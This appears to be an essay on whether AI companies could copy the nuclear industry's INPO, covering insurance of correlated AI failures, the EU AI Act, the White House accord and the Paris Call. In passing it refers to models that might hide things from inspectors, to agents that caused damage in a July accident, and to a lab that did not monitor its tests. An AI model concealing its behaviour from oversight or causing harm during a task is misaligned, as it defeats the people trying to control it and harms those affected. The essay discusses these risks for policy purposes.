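After Three Mile Island, American electricity companies realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other*, the sociologist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

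INPO collected fault reports from all the plants and sent out warnings. It also sent a team to each plant roughly every two years. The teams included staff on loan from other operators, who knew what a well-run control room looked like. INPO gave each plant a grade from 1 to 5, which it kept from the public but showed to the heads of all the companies at their annual meeting. The industry's own insurer charged less for plants with good grades.

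Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same two decades, American reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of the maximum possible. INPO probably deserves much of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules, and operators gained experience and earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

Pressure from colleagues was sometimes too weak. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to intervene if INPO failed.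 Both bodies also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

### Whether AI companies could do the same

In October 2026, Bhardwaj proposed in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies follow the nuclear industry's example. He described AI companies as hostages of one another, because a company that pushes ahead recklessly pressures the others to follow, and argued that they should act before they lose their credibility because of an accident.

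AI companies share some of the conditions that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and they use similar methods, so a fault at one is often relevant to the rest. A serious accident could also lead to rules that bind them all. But nuclear operators in 1979 usually had regional monopolies, so they could help each other run their plants without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from one company might learn how a rival trains its models. An accident at one company could also bring its competitors new customers.

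Cooperation between rivals can also break competition law. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suspects that the largest companies would welcome an official warning about superintelligence because it could excuse them from competing. This objection is stronger against a joint agreement to slow down than against mutual inspection, which need not affect prices or release dates. A government could approve inspection on the condition that it affects neither.

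Deciding what the inspectors should look for is harder. By 1979 engineers had run power reactors for over twenty years and broadly agreed on good practice, whereas AI developers change their methods every few months and still disagree about how to test an agent safely. Inspectors could check basic precautions, such as whether a company monitors its tests, more easily than they could judge whether a new model was hiding something. Checking basic precautions would have been enough to expose a serious weakness at OpenAI in 2026.

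The oil industry has already tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, independent of the industry's lobby group. The commission warned that competition and trade secrets would make cooperation harder than it had been for nuclear operators. Companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside the lobby group.

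An article in Lawfare proposes instead that the industry regulate itself under federal supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules that a government agency approves, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Federal supervision would provide the official backing that INPO had and an AI club would lack. The model isn't foolproof, since FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. Neither a club nor a supervised regulator would cover a foreign developer that declined to join, or someone running downloaded weights.

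### Insurance

An insurer can encourage safety by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them, as the boiler insurers did. This is difficult when many customers are exposed to the same fault. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI, but not a mistake by one developer that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once.

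Suppose 10,000 companies each want $1 million of cover against an AI failure that has a 1% chance of happening in a year. Claims average $100 million a year whether the companies fail independently or together. To cover the claims in 999 years out of 1,000, the insurer needs about $132 million if the failures are independent, but $10 billion if all the companies use one model and fail together. Investors want a return, say 8% a year, on money that has to stay available.

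| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Average yearly claims** | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Money kept available** | $132 million | $10 billion |
| **Yearly cost of keeping it** | $11 million | $800 million |
| **Price per company** | About $11,000 | $90,000 |

Each company would pay about eight times as much for protection against the same average loss. A large insurer could lower the price by using some of the same money to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes. It could also ask customers which AI models they use and limit its total exposure to each model. However, customers often don't know which models are in the products they buy.

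Many insurers would rather exclude the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But in 2025 several insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than their makers promised, through Armilla, a company that assesses the tools first.

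Exclusions keep an insurer solvent but leave the loss with the company that used the AI, or with the victims if the company cannot pay. They may make some companies more cautious, but they also remove the insurer's reason to inspect, and inspections were the most useful part of boiler insurance.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law in force that directly addresses the reach of AI models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

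Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order them withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission strong means of containing a shared fault in one company's service, but it can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

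The law presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this could miss a smaller model built into essential services while covering a large one that few people rely on. They prefer the approach of an earlier EU law on online platforms, which applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The gap is narrower than the threshold suggests, because the AI Act also lets the Commission consider a model's users when deciding whether to add it to the list.

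Their other, more serious objection is that the Act addresses systemic risk only within individual advanced models, so it misses dangers that arise when several models make the same mistake or when agents interact. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether it covers an accident like the one in July, in which the model that did most of the damage had never been on sale.

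### The White House accord and the Paris Call

American companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

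The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026) argues in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that it means little without enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The companies will also pay the auditors, who, unlike the boiler insurers, may lose more by refusing approval than by giving it. The accord could still help, because an outsider with full access might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its tests.

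The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, has more signatories and covers more of the routes. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other early lists have six countries and ten companies. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the call remains open to new signatories. This may explain part of the difference.

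Developers who signed promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would apply to agents like those of July if someone notices them. The signatories also want a rapid alert system so that one failure doesn't set off others, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from models with published weights but make no specific promise about it.

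*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta have signed the White House accord, but it does not include China either, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many capable models.

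None of the three measures deals directly with mistakes that models from different companies share. An auditor at each company could approve its model without anyone comparing the models. The measures also don't require a hospital or power company to be able to work without AI, although other European rules require essential services to have general backup plans.

These measures also leave out false military alarms. The AI Act exempts military uses, and neither the accord nor the Paris Call has rules for warning systems. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would keep an officer like Petrov involved, but it does not guarantee him a second source of evidence without the same fault as the warning system.
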